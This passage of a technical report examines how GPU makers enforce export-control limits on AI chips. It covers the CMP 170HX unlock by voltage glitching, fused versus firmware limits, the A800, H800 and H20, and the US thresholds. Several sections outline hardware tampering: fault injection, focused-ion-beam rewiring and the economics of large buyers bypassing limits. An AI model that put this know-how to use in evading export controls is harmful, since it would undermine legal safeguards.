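The second defeat changed the fuse settings themselves, as Kate (2026) reported on 10 November in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*. Her cards gained up to 80 GB of memory and between 120 and 126 working SMs, compared with the 108 that Nvidia enables on an A100. NVLink also worked again. The method takes more effort than installing a program, because the owner has to solder and then repeat the attempt for one to 48 hours, and a mistake can ruin the card, according to Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. The parts cost eight dollars, according to Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*. Other owners have reproduced the result, as Popular AI (2026) noted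 in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*.

Kate measured one card at 18% above an A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautioned that this claim is based on a single benchmark. The result is plausible because the card had 124 SMs, 15% more than an A100, but the benchmark did not test the Tensor Cores.

The change greatly increases the card's TPP, the measure that export rules use. The card could originally perform about 42 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of roughly 670. With the Tensor Cores restored, the same 70 SMs have a theoretical TPP of about 3,200. With 124 SMs, it would be about 5,700, compared with about 5,000 for an A100.

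The limit on the GA100 failed even though its fuses were as permanent as their makers promise, and Kate did not repair any blown ones. Blowing certain additional fuses on that chip relaxes a restriction, so an attacker who can blow fuses can gain access. She argues that in a secure design, blowing a fuse could only tighten a restriction, because nobody can economically reverse a blown fuse.

### Intel On Demand

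In late 2022, Intel launched On Demand, which let customers buy a server processor with some features turned off and pay to turn them on later. Intel offered it on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, either as a permanent licence for a single payment or as a metered service. Most of the features listed in a guide by the server maker Lenovo were accelerators, circuits for particular jobs such as compressing data, moving it around memory or distributing network traffic. Another option increased the amount of memory that a program could protect from the rest of the system. Customers turned features on by installing an activation key, and all processors in a server had to have the same features.

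The circuits were on the chip from the start, and the processor checked a signed licence before enabling them. This makes On Demand the closest commercial precedent for the licensed limits that researchers later proposed for AI chips, although it did not control the number of cores or their speed.

No bypass of the scheme has become widely known, but few people had much reason to look for one. The features mattered only to some server operators, who would have risked their support contracts to save a modest fee. The scheme failed commercially. Intel archived its public software repository for the scheme in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware concluded that the company had abandoned the idea. The next generation, Xeon 6, does not offer it, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Intel had already tried selling an activation code for extra cache and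 an additional processing feature on a cheap Pentium around 2010. Buyers disliked paying again for hardware they already owned, and Intel quickly dropped the offer after what TechRadar described as a hostile reaction.

### Do fused limits hold better than firmware limits?

| Product | How the maker enforced the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Phenom II, three cores | Unclear, but firmware could override it | Some owners restored the core within about two weeks |
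| AMD Radeon cards | Probably firmware on some units, laser cuts on others | Owners restored some units |
| BC-250 | Software settings | Owners restored up to all 40 units |
| Nvidia Lite Hash Rate | Driver, firmware and chip together | 70% restored after six months, nearly all after fifteen |
| Nvidia CMP 170HX | Fuses, signed firmware and missing board components | Software override after 57 months, fuse changes after 62 |
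| Intel On Demand | Signed licence checked by the chip | No widely known bypass; Intel dropped it |

Until 2026, people had defeated the firmware limits in these cases but not the fused ones. Intel's Alder Lake processors fit the same pattern, since some early buyers could use vector instructions that Intel meant to disable, until Intel turned to fuses. In a forum discussion of the H20, *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*, one commenter gave the common view that Nvidia fuses off SMs and that new firmware cannot bring them back.

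The CMP 170HX is a counterexample, because its limits failed in two ways. In the first, software overrode the values that the chip had read from its fuses, without changing the fuses. In the second, attackers changed the fuses themselves, but only by blowing more of them, because a blown fuse cannot be restored. Both attacks exploited the circuits and programs around the fuses, which outsiders can seldom inspect. A protection built into hardware in one GPU generation may be in software in the next.

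The CMP 170HX's limit lasted nearly five years, but for much of that time hardly anyone had a reason to attack it. Used cards sold for $100 to $200 shortly before the software unlock and for more than $1,000 soon afterwards, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*. The incentive had grown because large language models need a lot of memory. Kate also mentions that another researcher had found the same weakness independently. Two discoveries so close together suggest that the limit lasted partly because few people had tried to break it.

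Fused limits have still held up better overall. Makers have sold enormous numbers of chips with cores fused off, and public reports of anyone restoring them are rare. Some cases may have gone unreported, however, because a company that unlocked its own chips would have every reason to keep quiet. Pry's and Kate's results are for the GA100, and the H100's die, which is a generation newer, may not have the same flaws.

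The cases also differ in how much working hardware had been turned off, which matters for export limits because it determines how much a successful attacker gains. Only six of ASRock's 16 processors had two more good cores to recover, and defects ruled this out in the other ten. Nine of the ten mining cards that Kate examined had all 80 GB of memory working, and the tenth had 64 GB. Nvidia had turned off far more of the chip than defects required, as it later did with the H20.

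### Tampering and the size of the buyer

Hardware-security researchers usually judge protection against a particular kind of attacker, and they still use a classification that IBM engineers published in 1991. Its first class is clever outsiders, who have limited knowledge of the system and modest equipment. The second is knowledgeable insiders, who have specialised training and access to good tools. The third is funded organisations, which can assemble teams of specialists and analyse a design in depth. Most people who unlocked the chips above belong to the first class, and they had help from a few with the skills of the second.

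Attacks also differ in how far they intrude on the chip. Fault injection disturbs a working chip, for example through its power supply, so that it makes a mistake at a moment useful to the attacker. The equipment can be very cheap. Designers can add sensors to detect these disturbances, or have the chip read important values more than once and stop if the results disagree. These measures make attacks harder, but researchers have repeatedly succeeded in attacking chips that had some of them.

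An invasive attack opens the package and works on the circuits directly. A focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, can alter individual wires. The University of Washington charges about $165 an hour for the use of one with an operator, and a single modification can take less than an hour after about a day of preparation. Researchers have used such a machine to read the antifuse memory of a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. But an AI processor is a much harder target because it has smaller features and more layers of wiring, and shares its package with delicate memory stacks.

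If many chips share one secret key, an attacker has to extract it only once. But the attacker has to rewire each chip separately to enable more cores, and each attempt may destroy an expensive part.

Bypassing a limit therefore costs a company with thousands of cards less per card than a hobbyist with one. Finding a flaw may take a skilled team a year, which isn't worthwhile for a single card. Spread over 10,000 chips, a $5 million research effort would cost $500 per chip. If the flaw is in software, using it on each chip would add almost nothing to that cost. Even a method like Kate's would suit a large buyer, who could train technicians, run many attempts in parallel and accept some broken chips. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* compared a $2,500 mining card with a $20,000 A100. Over a thousand cards, that difference comes to $17.5 million.

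Large buyers have more to lose in other ways. They need chips that run for years without errors, and a core that passes a short test may still be unreliable. They prefer identical chips, because many training jobs run only as fast as the slowest chip, and unlocked chips vary. They also depend on the maker for repairs and software updates. Nvidia could write later drivers that don't work with altered chips, though Kate's cards ran on a standard driver and an owner could keep using an old version.

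A company with foreign customers may also fear legal action or the loss of future supplies. Those threats are less likely to deter a buyer that has government backing or can no longer buy better chips legally. Such a buyer would belong to IBM's third class of attacker, and no attacker of that class is known to have attacked any of the commercial limits described here.

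## The rule of October 2022 and chips with slower links

Nvidia first had to restrict its main AI chips for an export rule in the autumn of 2022. In late August the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best data-centre chips to China. Nvidia had expected about $400 million of such sales in one quarter, according to Fortune (2023). On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) issued a general limit, ECCN 3A090, which took effect on 21 October. BIS said it would presume against granting most licences, so the rule worked much like a ban for chips above the limit.

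### A limit with two conditions

The rule covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its interconnect bandwidth was at least 600 gigabytes per second.
- Its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length came to at least 4,800.

The bandwidth figure covered all the chip's connections except those to volatile memory, and the compute figure was the forerunner of TPP.

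BIS probably took both numbers from the A100. That chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by the bit length, and its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had said in August that the order it received covered chips that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in both respects.

A maker could avoid the limit by lowering either a chip's compute or its link speed. Disabling five of the A100's 108 SMs would have brought its compute down to about 4,760, but the H100 would have had to lose about 70% of its compute. Slower links would have taken both chips below the limit without disabling any cores. The condition on links also exempted gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale that month, exceeded 4,800 but had no NVLink.

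A technical note left the compute figure open to dispute. It set the bit length at the highest of any input or output. Read literally, this meant that an operation that multiplies 16-bit numbers and produces a 32-bit result counted as 32-bit, which would double the A100's figure to nearly 10,000. But the note's example counted 300 trillion operations at 16 bits as 4,800. The difference hardly mattered for Nvidia, because the A100 was over the threshold either way.

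### "Programmable to have"

The condition on links applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" 600 gigabytes per second. The most natural reading is that BIS accepted only fixed limits on links, not limits set in firmware. If a maker sold a chip with twelve working links and firmware that used only eight, an update could bring back the other four, so the chip would be programmable to have the higher rate and would still need a licence. If the maker had permanently disabled the four links with fuses, no update could restore them, and the chip would fall outside the rule.

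The text can be read in other ways. The phrase qualified only the transfer rate, so it did not clearly rule out a firmware limit on compute. The technical note assumed that both figures were the highest the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so a maker that advertised only the lower speed could have cited the note in its defence. The rule also covered field-programmable logic devices, whose circuits the customer configures after buying them, and BIS may have written "programmable" with those in mind.

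No known public guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addresses the point. *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), which BIS posted three weeks after the rule, and the January update, *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), deal mainly with factories, licences and the duties of US citizens. Neither discusses the word or how a maker must enforce a limit.

One commenter on the rule objected that programmable chips have no inherent communication or calculation capability, and asked for a practical manual. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it had considered a guide but decided to simplify the text instead. Another commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate. BIS answered that it was keeping this parameter, although the new thresholds in the same document do not include it.

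### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded with the A800. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reported that a specification posted by Omnisky, a Chinese distributor, listed the chip's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production in the company's third quarter, according to The Express Tribune. That quarter ended on 30 October, so production began within weeks of the rule at the latest. Nvidia could move so fast because it had known since August roughly what the limit would be and did not need a new die.

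In the same statement, Nvidia said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. This wording resembles the rule's, which suggests that Nvidia also thought a firmware setting would not be enough. A spokesperson added in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* that the hardware ensured compliance, but did not explain how.

Nvidia seems to have made the A800 by turning off a third of the A100's NVLink connections and leaving the others at full speed. A set-up guide for multi-GPU servers, which NVIDIA (2019) still updates, treats the two chips alike except for the number of these connections. The A100 has twelve, which carry 50 gigabytes per second each, so the A800's total of 400 gigabytes per second implies that it has eight. Nvidia has not disclosed whether it disabled the others with fuses, in the package or in some other way. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's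 A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* suggests that Nvidia may have used a lock like the one it had used against cryptocurrency miners, but offers no evidence.

The A800 uses the same GA100 die as the CMP 170HX mining card. In 2026, Kate got NVLink working again on the mining card by blowing additional fuses. Engineers call blowing a fuse "programming" it, so one could argue in hindsight that at least some GA100 dies were programmable to have faster links. Whether her method would work on an A800 depends on where Nvidia applied the limit on link speed.

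In early 2023 Nvidia added the H800, a version of the H100. Reports have given its NVLink bandwidth as 300, 400 or 450 gigabytes per second. The correct figure is 400, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that ran more than 2,000 of the chips. The paper states that Nvidia cut the rate from 900. The remaining 400 is split into 200 in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable in practice. The figure of 450 may come from early reports that the H800 had about half the H100's rate.

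| | A100 | A800 | H100 SXM | H800 SXM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| PCIe (GB/s) | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 664 | 464 | 1,028 | 528 |

The rule counted every connection, so the totals in the last row had to stay below 600 gigabytes per second. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had left a gap so it could later sell a version with 500 gigabytes per second. This would have been possible on the A800, since ten links and PCIe add up to 564. Nine links on the H800 would have given 578, but ten would have exceeded the limit.

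Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit performance. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, a guide to the card version, lists 0.8 teraflops, compared with tens of teraflops for an H100. The guide still advertises the H800 as tripling 64-bit performance, probably in text written for the H100. ECCN 3A090 does not explain the cut, because it counted only a chip's highest compute figure, which the H800 reached at shorter bit lengths. Nvidia may have wanted to keep the H800 outside other US controls, on computers and supercomputers, that measure 64-bit arithmetic.

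### Biren and Alibaba

The limit also affected Chinese chip designers, because many of them relied on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send the technology for making such a chip out of China if a Chinese company had developed that technology using certain US-controlled software. BIS said it did this because Chinese-designed chips had ended up supporting the country's military.

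In November 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Biren, a Shanghai start-up, were slowing their most advanced designs so that TSMC could keep making them. Biren's website had originally listed a transfer rate of 640 gigabytes per second for the BR100 processor, but by then listed 576. According to the newspaper, Alibaba had already paid for test production at TSMC and had to stop and change its design.

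Biren has not published how it lowered the rate. Changing the website had some legal value in itself, since the rule used the highest figure the manufacturer claimed. But if the silicon could still reach 640 with different settings, the BR100 would have remained "programmable to have" the higher rate. TSMC would have had trouble checking this from the wafer.

### Why slow links hurt training

How much slower links matter depends on how engineers divide the training of a large model among its GPUs. They can do so in several ways:

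- **Data parallelism.** Each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and trains on different text. The groups combine their results once per training step.
- **Pipeline parallelism.** Each GPU holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its output to the next. This needs little communication, but GPUs sit idle while they wait for their turn.
- **Tensor parallelism.** Several GPUs split each matrix multiplication and add up their partial results several times per layer.

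Tensor parallelism needs by far the fastest links, so engineers usually confine it to the eight GPUs of one server, where NVLink connects them.

A rough calculation shows the effect of slower links. Take one layer of a model that represents each token, or piece of text, as 8,192 numbers, and a batch of 8,192 tokens. Computing the layer's output takes about 13 trillion operations, which eight GPUs share equally. Twice per layer, they must add up partial results:

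8,192 × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 134 megabytes

With a common method, each GPU sends 1.75 times this amount, or 235 megabytes, each time. NVLink carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction on the H100 and 200 on the H800. At these theoretical speeds, the layer takes:

| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.7 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Exchanging results | 1.0 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Total | 2.7 ms | 4.0 ms |

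The H800 needs almost 50% longer even though its cores are just as fast. The real difference would be smaller, because chips never reach their theoretical arithmetic speed and can exchange some of the data while they compute.

The limit slowed traffic inside each server but not between servers. A typical cluster gives each GPU an InfiniBand network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, and clusters of H100s and H800s can use the same cards. A team could avoid much of the slowdown by moving less data inside each server.

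### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best-documented large training run on H800s produced DeepSeek-V3, a language model that matched leading closed models of its time on many tests. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. The main phase of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months. The full run used 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs.

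DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token goes to only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. But DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the GPUs constantly had to send tokens to one another. DeepSeek estimated that this communication would take about as long as the computation.

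DeepSeek's most direct response to the slower NVLink was to train without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues explain was inefficient at the H800's bandwidth. They still used it selectively when running the finished model. Without tensor parallelism, each GPU must hold more of the model's data in its own memory. DeepSeek made room by storing some intermediate results in 8-bit form, recomputing others when needed, and moving a running average of the parameters to the host computers.

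The company also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which lets a GPU calculate on one batch while another batch's data are in transit. DualPipe feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends, so GPUs spend less time waiting. According to DeepSeek-AI, nearly all the communication between experts takes place during computation. DualPipe requires the cluster to keep two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that feeding the pipeline from both ends later proved unnecessary.

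DeepSeek changed the model itself to suit the network. A token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, which would mean eight transfers over InfiniBand, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and GPUs there pass it on over NVLink. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic.

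This forwarding took up some of the chip's compute. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each GPU's SMs for communication during training, or about 15% if the H800 has 132 SMs like the H100. The export limit did not cause all of this loss, since an H100 would also need some SMs for communication.

Zhao and colleagues add that DeepSeek fitted each server with eight InfiniBand cards to make up for the lost NVLink bandwidth. But this was ordinary equipment, since Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight cards of the same speed.

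### How much the slower links cost

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how well it used its chips. Zhao and colleagues put the training at about 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens and the 2.664 million GPU-hours of the main phase, this comes to:

250 billion × 14.8 trillion ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 386 trillion operations per second per GPU

That is 39% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s with full NVLink. The comparison makes DeepSeek look more efficient than it was, because most of its multiplications used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. On the other hand, DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, which is harder to train efficiently. Still, the figures give no evidence that slower links severely limited the H800.

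They also don't show that the limit was harmless. DeepSeek has not published a comparison run on H100s, and its engineers put a lot of effort into communication. But much of that effort went into traffic between servers, which would have been just as slow with H100s. Only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism was clearly a result of the slower NVLink.

The number of chips DeepSeek had may have limited it more than the speed of their links. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

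A limit on links could slow systems much more when NVLink joins more than eight GPUs. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could produce text for a single user if communication were the only bottleneck. Over InfiniBand, the upper limit is 67 tokens per second. On Nvidia's later GB200 system, which joins 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, it would be about 1,200. The same formula gives about 400 if each GPU can send only 300 gigabytes per second, roughly what the 2022 threshold would have allowed. Some later proposals would accordingly restrict links between groups of chips.

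In October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released V3, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped interconnect bandwidth from its thresholds and based them on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS wrote that some chips outside the 2022 rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it covered, based on public reporting, comments on the rule and information from intelligence agencies. BIS named no chips and gave no measurements in that passage, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence, although the chip had more than three times the compute of the A100, which needed one.

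## The rule of October 2023 and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its new thresholds on 17 October 2023, and they took effect a month later. Slower links no longer exempted a chip, so Nvidia could not sell the A800 or H800 to China without a licence. It soon had a replacement, the H20, with about 15% of the H100's matrix performance. The new thresholds depend only on TPP and die area, so the H20 could still have full-speed NVLink and more and faster memory than the H100.

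### The new thresholds

A data-centre chip falls under the rule if it meets any row of this table:

| | TPP | Performance density | What a seller needs for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, usually refused |
| Upper tier | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, usually refused |
| Lower tier | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice |
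| Lower tier | 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice |

For a lower-tier chip, the seller notifies BIS and waits 25 days while the government decides whether to object. This option does not cover sales to military users. A chip that meets none of the rows needs no licence or notice under these thresholds.

BIS probably used the A100 as its benchmark again. The A100's die measures 826 mm², which gives a density of about 6.0, just over the upper-tier threshold of 5.92.

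The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. BIS described the workaround as "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together are equally powerful. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* quotes an official who called such designs "chiplet workarounds".

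Suppose a maker split the H100's design into four equal dies and sold each as a separate chip. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. The rule sets no limit on density below a TPP of 1,600, so splitting the design into ten equal dies, each with a TPP of about 1,583, would avoid the density limit. The maker could not put the ten dies into one package and count them separately, because TPP is the total for all the processing units on a chip. A buyer would have to connect ten packages to match one H100.

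The A800 and H800 already exceeded a TPP of 4,800, so dropping the condition on links was enough to cover them. Export Compliance Daily, however, reported that officials said the density test would catch them.

BIS also removed the ambiguity over bit length in the 2022 rule by counting only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. It extended the licence requirement to many more countries because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually".

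### Why unused silicon helps a chip comply

The technical notes to ECCN 3A090 make no exception for disabled cores, which therefore count towards the die area. The H20 uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100 and performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP and density are both just low enough to keep it out of the lower tier. With 32 more points of TPP, it would have reached 2,400, where the density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6, and its density would have been over the limit. With the same TPP on a die of 740 mm² or less, its density would have reached the 3.2 limit.

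The normal way to make a slower chip would have been to use a smaller die. If the cores fill half of the H100's die, as assumed in the earlier yield example, a new die with room for only 78 cores would measure about 627 mm². At the H20's speed, that chip would have a performance density of 3.8, and Nvidia would have had to cut its TPP to about 2,000 to stay out of the lower tier. By keeping the H100's die and leaving 66 cores disabled, Nvidia could therefore sell about 18% more computing performance per chip than with the smaller die.

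The thresholds imply a maximum TPP for each die area:

| Total logic die area | TPP must stay below |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 mm² | 1,600 |
| 600 mm² | 1,920 |
| 700 mm² | 2,240 |
| 750 to 1,500 mm² | 2,400 |
| 2,000 mm² | 3,200 |
| 3,000 mm² or more | 4,800 |

An 814 mm² die is thus large enough for the full TPP of 2,400. A package with two such dies could reach about 2,600, only 10% more than the H20 for twice the silicon.

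This reverses the usual goals of chip design. Engineers try to get the most performance from the smallest die, because area largely determines manufacturing cost. The doctoral thesis *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (Ning, 2025) calls the rules "counterintuitive" from that point of view. But the wasted area serves the regulator's purpose. Matching the peak compute of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, and so 6.7 times as much silicon, which makes it expensive to replace fast chips with many slow ones.

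### How Nvidia limited the H20

On 9 November 2023, about three weeks after the announcement, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China: the H20, L20 and L2 (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*). SemiAnalysis expected mass production within a month. As with the A800, Nvidia was reusing dies it already made.

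Nvidia has not disclosed how many cores the H20 has. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, reports 78 SMs, based on an entry in the results of Geekbench 6, a benchmark program. That is 59% of the H100's 132. The H20's matrix performance is 148 trillion operations per second, only 15% of the H100's 989 trillion, so Nvidia must have imposed another limit besides disabling SMs.

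The extra limit seems to affect only the Tensor Cores. The H20's general units still perform 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about two-thirds of the H100's 67 trillion. If its clock runs at the same 1.83 billion ticks per second as the H100's, the rate for each Tensor Core is:

148 trillion ÷ (78 × 4 × 1.83 billion) ≈ 259 operations per tick

An H100 Tensor Core performs 1,024 FP16 operations per clock cycle, and the H20's average about a quarter of that. Nvidia could have achieved this by disabling three of the four Tensor Cores in each SM, or by making all four wait between operations. It had already slowed one type of instruction on the CMP 170HX mining card, which ran combined multiply-adds at about 1/64 of their normal speed. Nvidia has not said which method it used on the H20, or whether fuses or firmware enforce it.

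The October 2023 rule removed the condition on link speed, including the phrase "programmable to have", so it is unclear whether a firmware limit would be enough.

If someone tries to unlock the chip, the undisclosed limit on Tensor Core speed matters more than the disabled SMs. Restoring the Tensor Cores to full speed on the 78 active SMs would raise the TPP to about 9,500, while increasing the number of active SMs to 132 without speeding up the Tensor Cores would raise it only to about 4,000.

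The H20's clock speed needs a limit too. If the Tensor Cores run at exactly a quarter of the H100's rate, a clock speed just over 1% higher than Nvidia's figures imply would bring the chip to 2,400. CSET found a similar problem with general-purpose processors, some of which have become fast enough at AI work to meet the thresholds. BIS had not said whether to calculate their performance from the base clock speed or from the higher speed they reach under favourable conditions.

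Nvidia also cut 64-bit performance to 1 trillion operations per second. Some cut was necessary, because the rule counts the highest TPP in any format, and 59% of the H100's 64-bit matrix rate would have given a TPP of about 2,500. But a much smaller cut would have been enough. As with the H800, Nvidia may have been trying to avoid the separate controls on supercomputers.

The H20's memory system is better than the H100's:

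| | H100 SXM | H800 SXM | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| L2 cache | 50 MB | 50 MB | 60 MB |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

In the H20, Nvidia seems to have enabled parts of the die that it disables in the H100. The H20 has 60 MB of L2 cache, the full amount on the die. Its memory capacity and bandwidth are both about 20% higher than the H100's, which suggests six HBM stacks instead of five. Nvidia also restored the NVLink speed that it had cut in the H800.

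### The L20, L2, RTX 4090D and MI308

Nvidia's other chips for China complied with the rule in different ways:

| | Die area | TPP | Performance density | Why the rule did not cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 814 mm² | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
| L20 | 609 mm² | 1,912 | 3.1 | TPP under 2,400 and density under 3.2 |
| L2 | 295 mm² | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP under 1,600 |
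| RTX 4090D | 609 mm² | 4,707 | 7.7 | Gaming card with TPP under 4,800 |

The RTX 4090D is a gaming card with 114 enabled SMs, compared with 128 on the ordinary RTX 4090. This modest cut was enough because the rule exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800, whatever their density, if the maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres. The L20 uses the same die, but Nvidia sells it for data centres and so had to limit its TPP to about 40% of the gaming card's.

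The exemption is based on the assumption that gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre chips. They have less memory and no NVLink, and Nvidia's driver prevents them from exchanging data directly with one another. That last limit is only in software, and *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that the start-up Tiny Corp. released a modified driver in June 2024 that enabled direct exchange on the RTX 4090.

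Other makers also adapted their chips. CSET lists Chinese versions of Intel's Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max. AMD has published little about its chip for China, the MI308. 3DTested's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* puts it in the same class as the H20. The MI308 belongs to a family of chips that combine many dies in one package. Another chip in that family, the MI300X, has roughly 2,400 mm² of logic. If AMD kept all of that silicon in the MI308, the density limit of 1.6 would allow a TPP of about 3,800, some 60% more than the H20's. AMD has not confirmed that it kept all of it.

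### Why decode depends on memory bandwidth

The rule set no limits on memory capacity, memory bandwidth, cache or links between chips. These features matter most when a company runs a finished model. The chip first reads the user's prompt (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode).

*LLMCompass*, by Zhang, Ning and colleagues, explains why prefill and decode need different hardware. During prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it uses each parameter many times after reading it from memory, and speed depends mostly on arithmetic. During decode, each new token depends on the previous one, so the chip has to read the parameters again for every token and spends most of its time waiting for memory.

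Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits. The parameters take up 70 GB, and each token needs about 140 billion operations. With one user and a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the theoretical times are:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill: arithmetic for the whole prompt | 0.57 s | 3.8 s |
| Decode: reading the parameters, per token | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Decode: arithmetic, per token | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |

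The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to read the prompt but then produces tokens about 19% faster, so it catches up after about 950 tokens. The H100 would therefore finish a short summary of a long document sooner, while the H20 would be faster for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. An operator can also use a different chip for each phase, such as a few H100s for prefill and H20s for decode.

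The comparison changes when the chip serves many users at once. It can read each parameter once and use it for everyone's next token, so more users means more arithmetic but no more reading of parameters. In this example, the H20 needs more time for arithmetic than for reading above 37 users, and the H100 becomes faster than the H20 at about 44.

The H20 again has the advantage in long conversations. To produce each new token, the chip has to read stored intermediate results for every earlier token, called the KV cache. Users cannot share this cache, so each additional user increases the memory traffic. The cache also takes up memory. After loading the 70 GB model, the H20 has 26 GB left and the H100 has 10 GB, so a single H20 can hold 2.6 times as much conversation. This ratio is smaller when an operator spreads the model over several chips.

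Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The H20's extra bandwidth alone accounts for most of that advantage, and its larger memory could explain the rest. But they published the estimate before Nvidia started mass production, and it cannot apply to prefill or to large batches of short conversations.

Simulations also show that decode depends little on compute. Zhang and colleagues built a program that predicts how fast a chip design would run a language model. When they halved the compute and on-chip memory of an A100-like design, it kept 95.3% of its original performance. Limiting only TPP therefore does little to slow decode. The US government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

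### The case for architectural limits

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025), Ning and Wentzlaff of Princeton examined how much performance a designer could get while obeying the rules. They identified the chip features constrained by the limits on TPP, device bandwidth and performance density, then compared many compliant designs to find those that ran language models fastest.

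The best designs were 4% faster in prefill and 27% faster in decode than the baseline, a restricted device. This difference fits the calculation above. Prefill depends mainly on compute, which the rules cap, so a better design can gain only a little. Decode depends more on features that the rules do not limit.

These figures are for simulated designs, each of which would need a new die. Nvidia got a similar advantage in decode at much lower cost by reusing the H100's die.

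Ning and Wentzlaff also asked how well a regulator can predict a chip's real performance from the figures in a rule. A rule that limits only TPP treats chips with the same TPP as equal, but two such chips, like the H100 and H200, may run the same model at very different speeds. With a better measure, chips rated as equal would differ less in speed.

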